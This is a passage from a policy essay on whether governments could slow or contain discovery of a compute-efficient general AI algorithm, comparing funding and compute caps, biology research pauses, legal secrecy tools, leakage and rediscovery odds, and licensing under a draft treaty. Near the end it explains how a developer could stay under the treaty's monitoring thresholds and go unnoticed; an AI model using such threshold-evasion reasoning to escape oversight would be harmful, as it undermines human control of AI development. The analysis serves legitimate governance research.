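These companies have different goals. Unconventional AI wants each operation to use less energy, which would make FLOP cheaper but not reduce the number a training run needs. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, co-founded AMI Labs. According to Asterisk, his ideas about the route to general AI overlap substantially with Byrnes's. David Silver of Ineffable Intelligence led the work on AlphaZero, the system Byrnes uses as his analogy for brain-like AI.

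Investors who supply a billion dollars probably do not expect ten chips to be enough to train general AI. This fits Greenblatt's prediction that a new approach would be expensive when it first worked. Private money is now so plentiful that a public funder who refused to support such research would no longer be cutting off its main source of income.

### How much computing a discovery needs

If governments cannot steer funding, they might try to slow discovery by limiting the computing power available for experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tests how much this would achieve. It lists 36 pre-training advances used in two openly available models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each advance, it estimates the total FLOP used in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware.

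Some of the most important advances needed little computing power. The experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight chips. A single H100 at peak speed could do the same amount of computation in about 11 hours. Nine of the 36 advances used almost no FLOP, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be shown to work without a full training run. Some advances that used little computation in total still required a lot of hardware for a short time. The experiments for ZeRO, a technique for training very large models across many chips, used the equivalent of 50 H100s.

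Barnett then found that a cap on total operations at the level of GPT-2's training, about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, would have ruled out only about half of the advances, as would a cap of eight H100s. Researchers under a cap would also have run smaller experiments or let their machines run for longer, so the real effect would have been weaker still.

Discovery may take more computing power than these figures suggest, because they leave out failed experiments, the earlier work on which each paper built, the larger trials that often come later, and the private research of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Among advances that needed a significant amount of computation, the FLOP used also grew about 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware about 2.1-fold, both faster than chips were getting cheaper. If this continued, the median advance in 2028 would use about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP,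 and a cap at that level might slow progress in language models.

Limiting laboratories' hardware would do little about low-compute general AI. All 36 advances improved one existing kind of model, and scarcity would encourage researchers to look for methods that need less compute, as Barnett himself warns. A laboratory with eight H100s could also complete the training run that Byrnes imagines, 2 × 10²² FLOP, in about a month at peak speed. A monthly limit on operations would be stricter. At 10²¹ FLOP a month, an example Barnett gives, the same run would take 20 months. But one H100 can use up that allowance in under 12 days, so officials would have to meter individual chips in ordinary laboratories. Even then, the limit would allow the kind of small experiments that might reveal the algorithm.

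### Two pauses in biology

Biologists have twice asked one another to hold off on experiments before anyone had made the organism they feared. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining DNA from different sources. One kind would give bacteria new toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would insert DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses.

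The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume work under safeguards that grew stricter with the estimated risk, though they ruled out a few experiments. The National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976, and laboratories it funded had to follow them. Companies did not have to, although many said they would. The agency began to relax the rules within a few years, as experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated.

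In December 2024, 38 scientists made a similar request in *Science* about mirror-image bacteria. Many of life's molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form, and living things use only one form of each. A bacterium made of the opposite forms might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, which recognise many threats by their shape. Nobody can yet build one, and the group thought that doing so would take at least a decade. They recommended that nobody try, and that funders not pay for such work, without compelling evidence that it would be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. Scientists discussed the risk at international meetings in 2025, including one in Paris. The recommendations had no legal force and did not oppose research on individual mirror-image molecules, which may be useful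 as medicines.

Both requests were specific about what scientists should not do. Berg's group described two kinds of experiment that any molecular biologist could recognise, and a self-replicating mirror cell would be easy to identify, though nobody has made one. Few laboratories had the skills, and in 1974 many of them depended on the same funder. The scientists who made the request were the ones whose own research it would restrict, and they could continue with related work.

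A pause on efficient learning algorithms would have none of these advantages except perhaps the last. Nobody can specify which experiment to postpone, because anyone who could describe the missing algorithm that well would already have most of it. The mirror-life group had at least ten years' notice of a goal that would need many visible steps, while on Byrnes's estimate governments would have at most two years' notice.

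### Telling the dangerous work from the rest

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that campaigns to pause AI target large language models and do not reach the people who post toy models on arXiv, a public server for scientific papers. A researcher who hopes to replace language models can tell the campaigners that he dislikes those models too. Almost everyone Byrnes can think of who does the most dangerous work already describes it in safety terms such as "controllability", "robustness", "adaptability" and "interpretability". He believes that they are sincere but mistaken, and that they will convince regulators too.

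The workshop reports do promise robust systems in place of brittle ones, and *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* promises safe and interpretable ones. But robustness is a real part of safety, and Mineault and colleagues make it one of their three headings, so a grant officer learns little from the word, whichever side is right. It would be more useful to ask what a successful project would reveal about general learning, and whether it would reveal anything about how to set an AI's goals.

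That question separates projects well only if Byrnes's theory of the brain is roughly correct. If the efficient algorithm comes instead from steady improvements to the Transformer, or from reinforcement learning that isn't based on the cortex, a funder could hold back the wrong field for years. It would also slow medical research. Asterisk suggests that studying the brain's steering circuits could help explain addiction, depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and scientists cannot always study those circuits separately from the regions they train.

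It is also late to start withholding support from research on the cortex. Byrnes expects that once people understand in outline how the brain works, they will be able to draw on about 100,000 existing papers for the details. Funding more research on drives and reward functions is the safer half of the policy, because even if Byrnes is wrong, it will teach scientists something about the brain, and perhaps about how to train other kinds of AI.

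Slowing or steering research through funding decisions does little to restrict civil liberties, because a funder who turns down a proposal does not forbid anyone to pursue it. For the same reason, it would not stop a start-up that already has funding. Stopping one would take a legal permit requirement, or an agreement among the few who know the method to keep it secret.

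## Keeping an efficient algorithm secret

If someone found a way to train general AI on a few chips, only a few people would know the method at first. They might keep it secret by choice, or because their employer or a government ordered them to. How long it stayed secret would depend on who discovered it, what the law could make them do, and how close other groups were to finding it. Most precedents are American, and in several, officials tried to hide ideas that private citizens had worked out for themselves.

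### What companies already hide

Companies hide their methods to stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, data and training method, and other leading developers have become similarly secretive. A company can limit which employees see the code, split the work between teams and have everyone sign a confidentiality agreement. American law treats a method as a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to hide it. Stealing a trade secret for a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison.

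Trade secret law protects the owner only against theft and broken promises of secrecy. A competitor may lawfully work out the same method independently or by studying a product it has bought. The owner is also free to publish the method, so the law would not stop a discoverer who wanted recognition more than money. Many of the researchers Byrnes worries about already post their results online.

Companies do sometimes keep quiet for the public's sake. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December three US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of "recent discoveries" affecting some of the encryption now in use. The agencies, which included the National Security Agency (NSA), the body that breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, saw no immediate and widespread threat. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports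 that the NSA did not name the companies or the algorithms. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reports that the head of the internet company Cloudflare confirmed that officials had briefed his firm, and said, "No, we can't give you all the details yet."

An efficient AI algorithm would be harder to handle this way. A company earns little by keeping a weakness in everyone's encryption secret, while a method that cut the cost of training a thousandfold could be worth billions. Companies can also publish an encryption weakness once people have replaced the vulnerable systems. No replacement would make a general AI algorithm harmless, so delaying publication would help only if people used the time well, such as by researching how to control the system or defend likely targets.

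### Scientists who agreed to wait

Physicists tried voluntary secrecy at the start of the nuclear age. In early 1939, weeks after German chemists reported that they had split uranium, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in New York and Paris not to publish measurements of the neutrons that fission releases. The figures would show whether a chain reaction, and so a bomb, was possible. Enrico Fermi in New York reluctantly agreed to wait. The arrangement ended that spring because Frédéric Joliot's three-person group in Paris refused and published its measurements. The Americans then published too.

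The second attempt went better. In 1940, with Europe at war, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send him papers on fission, and a committee asked authors to delay the sensitive ones. Authors kept their claim to priority because the journals recorded when each paper had arrived. Louis Turner's 1940 paper on what became the plutonium route to a bomb was not published until 1946. Szilard also persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that very pure graphite could be used in a reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite, rejected it and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed them. The committee did not catch everything. Two Americans published the discovery of neptunium, the step before plutonium, in June 1940, and the sudden absence of fission papers was a clue for foreign scientists.

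American cryptographers later accepted a similar review, after several years of conflict with the government. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes how an NSA employee wrote to a professional society in 1977, in his own name, warning that presenting certain papers at a conference could lead to prosecution under arms export law. The society held the conference anyway, and the government took no action. In 1980 the NSA told the National Science Foundation that publishing the likely results of two research proposals would seriously harm national security. Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, who wrote the proposals, were two of the inventors of RSA, a method that still protects much of the internet.

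A study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's own lawyer then proposed a compromise. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. It proposed that authors send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would return them promptly and explain any changes it wanted, as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser, but compliance was voluntary. By 1982 the agency had reviewed about 46 papers, objected to two, and settled both cases with the authors.

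The NSA still feared that a "blockbuster", a single paper with a radical breakthrough, would slip through the system. A paper presenting an efficient algorithm for general AI would be a blockbuster in this sense.

The arrangement also relied on conditions that AI research lacks. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA understood the subject because it made and broke codes itself. The main track of NeurIPS, one of several large AI conferences, received more than 21,000 submissions in 2025. If reviewers objected to the same share of papers as the NSA did, they would dispute about 900 from that conference alone, and they might still miss a crucial paper because it looked like a dull result on a toy model. Authors can also post a paper online before any reviewer has read it.

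Voluntary review could still help when researchers realise what they have found. They would need someone to tell, as cryptographers now have. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) reports that 21 researchers have formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose members serve independently of their employers and advise on how to disclose a new weakness. An AI counterpart could cheaply advise a frightened discoverer, but it would have to exist before the discovery, and its members would learn the secret when consulted.

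### Orders to keep quiet

The United States has several ways to compel secrecy, but most of them miss a private discovery in AI.

Of these laws, only patent law routinely reaches privately owned inventions in any field. An applicant has to describe the invention to officials, who see the description before the public does. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, a defence agency that thinks disclosure would harm national security can have the Commissioner of Patents order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Each order lasts up to a year, and the Commissioner renews it if the agency says the national interest still requires it. The inventor may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. Anyone who knowingly breaks an order risks a fine of up to $10,000, two years in prison or both, according to PolicyRisk's *§186 Penalty*.

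Invention secrecy orders are common. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* counts 6,471 in effect at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. Officials imposed 356 new orders that year and lifted 40. Of the 674 new orders in the five years to 2024, 76 fell on private inventors. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) calls orders on private inventors "constitutionally suspect" because they stop private citizens from speaking. George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received one after he invented an encryption device. The order gave no reasons and no end date, and officials withdrew it in June 1978 after public protests.

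A patent secrecy order can cover an algorithm only if someone applies to patent it. A company that wanted to hide its algorithm would not apply, since patents are normally published, and a researcher who wanted credit could post a paper instead. American courts are also reluctant to allow patents on mathematical methods.

Classification is stricter but covers less. Executive Order 13526 of 2009 lets officials classify only information that the government owns, controls or has paid someone to produce, and it bars them from classifying basic research that is not clearly related to national security. A privately funded start-up falls outside the order unless it accepts a government contract. Officials could offer a contract that includes funding and protection against spies, but the staff would then need security clearances.

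The government can also restrict publication through research grants. When the National Science Foundation funded Adleman in 1980, it required him to report any result that might need classification and to delay publication for up to 60 days while officials decided. The foundation could put the same condition in grants for research on general learning algorithms. The condition would bind universities but not the newest companies in this field, which have private investors.

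The Atomic Energy Act sets a stricter rule for nuclear weapons. Its category of "Restricted Data" includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, whoever produces it. Lawyers call this information "born secret", because it is classified from the moment someone thinks of it, and only the government can release it. Congress could write a similar law for AI, but it would struggle to define what the law covered. A physicist knows when he is designing a bomb, but a student could improve a learning rule without seeing where it leads. A definition broad enough to cover the student's work would also cover much of computer science and some of neuroscience.

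Export law comes closest to controlling ordinary technical knowledge. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country, although permanent residents are exempt. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recounts that in earlier decades officials applied the rules on technical data to open scientific meetings within the country because foreigners might attend. Today's rules exempt published information and "fundamental research", meaning work whose results scientists normally share. This protects universities, but it also lets a discoverer escape the rules by publishing. Export law could therefore help a laboratory keep an efficient algorithm from foreign employees, but it could not stop the laboratory from making the algorithm public.

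The US government has begun to use export powers against finished AI systems. According to Antipov (2026), in *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе. Чего на самом деле боится американская разведка*, it ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to shut off access to its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, with little explanation. Officials later let a limited group of American partners use Mythos 5 again, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The order worked because one known company ran the models on its own service, but officials could not recall an algorithm from people who had already read it.

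### What the courts decided and left open

American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that block something before it is published. In 1979 the government nevertheless obtained one against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had used only unclassified sources. The government replied that he had combined concepts that nobody had published together.

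In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin sided with the government. He concluded that the article contained ideas he could not find in public sources, and he accepted that it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He also cited a "disparity of risk", since wrongly silencing the magazine could be corrected later but wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war. In 1971, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought the most important difference between the cases was that a specific law, the Atomic Energy Act, forbade this disclosure.

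The order lasted a few months. Physicists at a government laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* describes how the Department of Energy classified their letter and seven newspapers printed it anyway. After another letter appeared in print, the government dropped the case, an appeals court cancelled the order, and the magazine published the article in November. No higher court decided whether Congress may declare a private person's own ideas secret from the moment they are conceived.

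Two later cases concerned computer code. The State Department treated encryption software as a weapon until 1996, when the Commerce Department took over most of the licensing. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states held that his code was speech and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, because officials had too much discretion and applicants had no quick way to reach a judge. The full court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, so the ruling is not binding. The government relaxed the rules in early 2000, before the court could rehear the case.

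Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Officials had told him that he needed a licence to export code in electronic form, but not to export a printed chapter containing the same code. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, since programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that the government has more power to regulate code than ordinary prose, because code also makes computers do things. The court sent the case back to be reconsidered under the relaxed rules, without deciding whether the old ones had been lawful.

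Under these rulings, a government that wanted to suppress a paper on general AI would have a strong argument about harm but little legal basis. Warren reassured himself that "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", because the bomb also takes a large industry. An algorithm that ran on ten chips would not need one. But Warren had a statute to apply, and nobody doubted that hydrogen bombs worked. A judge asked to suppress an untested learning algorithm would need evidence that it was dangerous, and the only early evidence might be experts' guesses about what it would lead to. By the time somebody had trained a system that settled the question, the algorithm might already have spread.

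### How long a secret would last

Even a discoverer who wanted to keep the method secret might not manage it for long. In November 2026 an Anthropic employee posted a 283-page paper in a chat group for about 20 cryptographers due to meet at MIT, and asked them to share it only with close collaborators. According to CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic*, rumours soon spread that the company had broken RSA-2048, a common form of encryption. The rumours were false. The paper gave a theoretical attack on two newer standards, and Anthropic published it about two weeks after sharing it. A leaked AI algorithm would probably cause less confusion, because anyone with ten chips could check whether it worked.

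Secrets can also leak when employees change jobs. California, home to many AI companies, doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. A former employee must not reveal the old employer's secrets, but it is hard to prove that an idea came from memory of the old job. Tighter limits on where experts may work would create other problems.

An efficient algorithm could also be stolen. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade secret theft. He had copied more than a thousand files about Google's AI data centres to a personal account, and the company found out more than a year after he began. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report, which Reuters could not verify, that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3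 of RAND's five levels of AI security. RAND, a research institute, designed level 3 to resist organised criminals and insiders, and the two levels above it to resist states.

RAND drew up those levels to protect model weights, the parameters of a trained system. An algorithm is harder to guard. If a company limited traffic leaving its network to one megabit a second, stealing a terabyte of weights would take about three months, but stealing a thirty-page description of the algorithm in plain text would take less than a second. An employee could also memorise the main ideas and leave without taking a file.

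Outsiders can sometimes infer a secret from what its owner displays. Warren's opinion mentions the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from photographs in *Life* magazine. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning from users. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model and explained how it had trained it. According to Mint's *Caution*, the press reported a design method in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, called "recurrent depth", within about a week of the launch. The reports gave competitors the name of a general idea that academics had studied for years, but not the recipe. But a company that sold general AI running on surprisingly few chips would reveal that a recipe existed.

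Measured leads in AI are short. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones in roughly three to four months on average. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States alone stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing a worldwide ban, the next developer would take perhaps a couple of years. These figures are for the present kind of AI, where competitors broadly know how to proceed and can train on one another's outputs. A truly new method might take longer to copy if nobody leaked it, but less time once outsiders had the main idea, because they could test each version with little computing power.

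### Finding the same thing twice

Even without leaks or theft, someone else may make the same discovery. Suppose 20 other groups are looking for the algorithm, and each has a 5 per cent chance of finding it in a given year. If their chances are independent, the probability that all of them fail that year is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 64 per cent. With five groups, it is about 23 per cent. For *n* groups that each have a yearly chance *p*, it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

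| Other groups searching | At least one succeeds within a year, if each has a 5% chance | The same, if each has a 10% chance | Time until success is as likely as not, at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 19% | 6.8 years |
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 2.7 years |
| 20 | 64% | 88% | 8 months |

The 5 per cent is illustrative, since nobody knows the real figure. Groups that read the same papers and try the same ideas tend to succeed or fail together, so the chance that at least one succeeds is lower than the table suggests. But a first discovery means that the necessary ingredients are probably already public, so the other groups' chances may be higher than previously thought. A rumour that the algorithm exists would raise those chances further, because researchers work harder on a problem once they know it has a solution.

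Secrecy can keep *p* down by denying other groups hints, but it does not reduce *n*. To keep the secret for several years, a government would also have to limit the number of groups searching, through licensing or an international agreement.

Some technical secrets have lasted much longer than others. Staff at the British signals agency GCHQ devised the two main methods of public-key encryption in 1973 and 1974 and kept them secret. American academics independently published one in 1976 and the other, RSA, in 1977. The secrets had lasted two and four years, although only a handful of people outside the agencies were working on the problem. The hydrogen bomb spread much more slowly. Warren noted that only five countries had one 26 years after the first American test, but those countries had also needed factories and rare materials. An efficient AI algorithm would be more like the encryption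 methods, which anybody with a computer could use.

AI may shorten the time before another group finds the same algorithm. Joshua Achiam, formerly OpenAI's chief futurist, has argued that secrecy will protect less than it used to. ITmedia's *AI時代は「技術を隠す」戦略が通用しない* explains that this is because a competitor could use AI to reach the same result without stealing anything. If AI tools doubled each group's yearly chance of finding the algorithm from 5 to 10 per cent, the secret would last about half as long.

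### What secrecy costs

Keeping an algorithm secret prevents outsiders from checking it. According to The Block, Anthropic used one of its models to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed encryption scheme, and the designers withdrew the scheme after Anthropic reported the attack in July 2026. The cryptographer Chris Peikert wants AI companies to give academics access to their best models and to report failed attacks as well as successful ones. Independent experts also judged that Anthropic's November discovery would need far more computing power than existing attacks that are already impractical. If the paper had stayed secret, the public would have had only the rumours. Similarly, if a company misjudged an AI algorithm that it kept secret, outsiders could not correct the mistake.

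Secrecy would also hurt safety research, because only people who knew the algorithm could test their ideas on it. Byrnes thinks researchers are nowhere near ready to control brain-like AI. The secret holder could share the algorithm with a few outside safety researchers, but each extra person would make a leak more likely. It would be easier to publish work on an AI's drives and reward function while withholding the learning algorithm, which fits the order of research that Byrnes prefers. Outsiders could then propose goals for the system, but the secret holder would have to test them.

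Secret rules also tend to favour those who help to write them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes how the White House showed its unpublished rules for reviewing advanced models mainly to large companies and largely left out open-source developers. In *The Progressive*'s case, Warren classified one of his own opinions, and the government did not let the defendants read it. An AI researcher under a similar order might be unable to learn the reasons for it or ask colleagues to help challenge it.

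Whoever held the algorithm would also have great power. A company could use it to replace workers or outcompete whole industries before anyone else understood how, and a government could use it for surveillance or war. Cryptographers faced a milder version of this problem. The NSA judged which of their papers were dangerous, but it also had its own reasons to want weaker encryption in other countries. Davida, the only member of the study group to vote against voluntary review, feared that it would become compulsory.

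A defensible secrecy arrangement for AI would need an end date, reviewers who do not profit from the secret, and a judge who can see the evidence. Even then, the secret would last only months if 20 other groups were close to finding the algorithm. The drawbacks of secrecy are much easier to justify when few groups are searching and the holders have already planned how to use the time.

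## Licensing research into general learning algorithms

A government could reduce the number of groups searching for an efficient algorithm by making the search illegal without a licence. Barnett thinks that caps on laboratories' computing power would probably also need a legal framework. No country yet requires a licence to study learning algorithms, so the best evidence comes from biology, where governments have licensed contested or dangerous research since the 1990s, and from a detailed proposal for an AI treaty.

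### What would trigger the duty to apply

If ten chips are enough to train general AI, officials cannot use training compute to decide which projects need a licence. They could instead consider a project's purpose, its methods, how efficiently the resulting system learns, or what that system can do. Rules on biological research have used a version of each of these criteria.

| Trigger | Version in biology | Version for AI | Weakness |
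|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | US rules cover work that seeks to make a virus more dangerous | Projects meant to produce general learning | Researchers describe their own aims |
| Method | US rules since 1976 cover work with recombinant DNA | Projects that use reinforcement learning or imitate the cortex | Catches much harmless work and misses new methods |
| Measured result | US rules also cover work that turns out to make a virus more dangerous | Methods that learn from far less data or compute than the best known | Nobody knows the result until the experiment is over |
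| Capability | British law sets a limit on how far a human embryo may develop in the laboratory | Systems that do well on many unrelated tasks | The algorithm already exists by then |

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, is moving away from regulating research by its method, which has proved a poor guide to danger. The guidelines it wrote after the Asilomar meeting cover work with recombinant or synthetic DNA. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes to cover all biohazards instead and to cut paperwork for low-risk work. The new scope would include natural pathogens, toxins and prions, according to NIH's comparison of the old and new rules (2026).

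An AI licensing office could use the four triggers in sequence. A project's aim and method would determine whether it had to be registered, researchers would have to stop and report any surprising result, and capability tests would catch whatever the earlier checks had missed.

### From application to penalty

The newest model for such a procedure is the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It covers "gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and forbids federal funding where the result would be dangerous. The lead researcher must decide whether a project could produce any of seven outcomes, such as a microbe that spreads more easily or resists treatment, and certify the answer in writing. If the project could, the researcher and a committee of at least five experts at the institution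 weigh the risks and benefits. If an agency wants to fund the project, they also write a plan for limiting the risks. A single outside body then advises the agency, within 90 days if feasible.

After approval, the committee reviews the project at least once a year. A researcher whose work unexpectedly meets the definition must stop work immediately and inform the funding agency within 24 hours. Failing to recognise and report this can lead to the loss of federal life-science funding for up to five years. The outside body may also randomly check up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers reported no danger.

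An AI licence could follow the same steps. A university or company would apply, name a person responsible, and submit its research plan, training code, hardware details and planned tests. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes several ways to inspect such work. Researchers could register plans in advance and submit results before publishing them. AI tools could read an organisation's code and report to inspectors only whether it broke the rules, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors could also work full-time inside the riskiest organisations, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. The licence might limit the size of each experiment, require machines without an internet connection, and specify a result at which work must stop.

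Scher accepts that it is hard to predict where research will lead. He expects registration mainly to prevent accidental violations and to make it harder for deliberate violators to plead ignorance. He considers prison sentences plausible for unlicensed work. His guess, which he calls speculative, is that criminal penalties would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If such penalties cut the number of groups searching for an efficient algorithm from 20 to two, and each group had a 5 per cent chance of success a year, the chance of a discovery within a year would fall from 64 to 10 per cent. However, the two remaining groups would be the ones most willing to break the law.

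A licensing office can order a laboratory to destroy an illegal virus. It can seize computers from an unlicensed AI project, but the researchers would still know the method.

### What licensing has done in biology

Britain has licensed research on human embryos since 1991. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority approves each project separately, only for purposes that Parliament has listed, and only if the work needs embryos. Nobody may keep an embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days, or beyond the appearance of the "primitive streak", the first sign of a body axis, if that comes sooner. Working without a licence is a crime. Approval can take only a few months. Kathy Niakan of the Francis Crick Institute in London applied in September 2015 to edit genes in embryos, then a new and controversial technique, and received her licence on 1 February 2016.

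The definition of an embryo caused more trouble. The 1990 Act described one in terms of completed fertilisation, but after the cloning of Dolly the sheep, scientists could foresee making embryos without it. In November 2001 the High Court ruled that cloned embryos fell outside the Act. Parliament passed an emergency law against reproductive cloning within weeks, and higher courts later decided that the Act had covered cloned embryos all along. More recently, scientists have grown embryo-like structures from stem cells, which the Act does not clearly cover. British scientists adopted a voluntary code for them in 2024.

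Since 2002, American law on "select agents" has required any laboratory that holds one of several dozen listed microbes and toxins to register, accept inspections and submit its staff to FBI checks. A list leaves little doubt about who must apply, but it misses whatever is not on it. In 2017 a Canadian team announced that it had used DNA bought by mail order to rebuild horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox that was not on the list.

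Inspectors did not always catch violations by registered laboratories either. In 2006, Texas A&M University failed to report that a worker had caught brucellosis. After a campaign group found out through a public-records request, the authorities suspended the university's work on listed agents, and the university paid a $1 million fine. Dias and colleagues estimated in 2010 that the tighter laws had also made research on anthrax and Ebola two to five times as expensive per published paper.

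Gain-of-function research is the closest parallel to AI, because in both fields the danger is what an experiment might produce. In 2011 two teams made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in this way. The pause affected 21 projects, and officials later exempted ten of them. When it ended in December 2017, a committee began reviewing individual proposals, and it reviewed only three in its first three years.

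The effect of the definition depended heavily on who applied it. In 2016 NIH officials decided that the pause did not cover experiments with altered bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, which the American group EcoHealth Alliance was funding with an NIH grant. They required the group to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. One altered virus grew much better in mice. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly, which the group disputed. The condition was clear and measurable, but NIH relied on EcoHealth to apply it.

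A stricter policy was about to take effect in May 2025 when President Trump ordered a new one with a broader definition. Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed by September with no policy, and there were signs that NIH was still funding risky work. The government finished the policy in July 2026. Even then, projects that officials had flagged in 2025, before anyone had settled what the ban covered, remained paused until NIH could write its own detailed rules, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

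*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the new policy replaces a limited list of pathogens with a test of what the research could lead to. The policy applies to any biological agent, including those that attack crops, if the consequences for society could be serious. A Senate bill before the U.S. Congress is narrower, covering only work that might make a potential pandemic pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. In *Headwinds and harm*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson accuses critics of the policy of confusing gain-of-function research in general with the dangerous kind, which he says was always the real subject. Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) fear that the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for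 outbreaks.

Two gaps in this policy matter for AI. It binds only researchers and institutions that receive federal money, and its drafters acknowledge that stopping private work would require a new statute. It also exempts purely computational research, even research that designs new organisms, unless a country or institution of concern is involved. The rules apply once somebody plans to make the organism. Research on learning algorithms is entirely computational, so it has no such physical step at which officials could intervene.

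### The draft agreement

The most complete proposal for restricting AI research is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, published in November 2025. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. These two countries would form an Executive Council, which could act only by consensus, and a Coalition Technical Body would run the system day to day.

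The draft combines limits on computing with limits on research. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs need no approval. The coalition would also monitor every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s.

The team expects readers to dislike the ban on research and agrees that such bans are normally a bad idea, but gives three reasons for this one. First, steady algorithmic progress would eventually force the coalition to monitor home computers, which the team considers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Second, progress can jump, perhaps with little warning. By one estimate, the Transformer alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at 3× a year. Third, a different approach to AI might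 succeed, probably with far less computing power, and the team admits that the agreement "would not be robust" to this.

Byrnes's brain-like AI would be such an approach, and if his figures are right, the chip rules would fall far short of preventing it, leaving only the research restrictions to do so. His guess of 2 × 10²² FLOP is only twice the reporting threshold. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the coalition would leave unmonitored, could finish such a run in about two weeks at peak speed. A developer who ignored the duty to report would probably go unnoticed, and if the algorithm needed half as much compute as Byrnes guesses, the developer would have nothing to report.

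### Article VIII

Article VIII sets out those restrictions. It covers any research, in machine learning or another branch of AI, that would materially advance towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. The first example is work on general-purpose training methods that would greatly increase capability or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required". The others are methods that spread a training run over many sites or evade the thresholds, better ways of making AI chips, and better chip designs.

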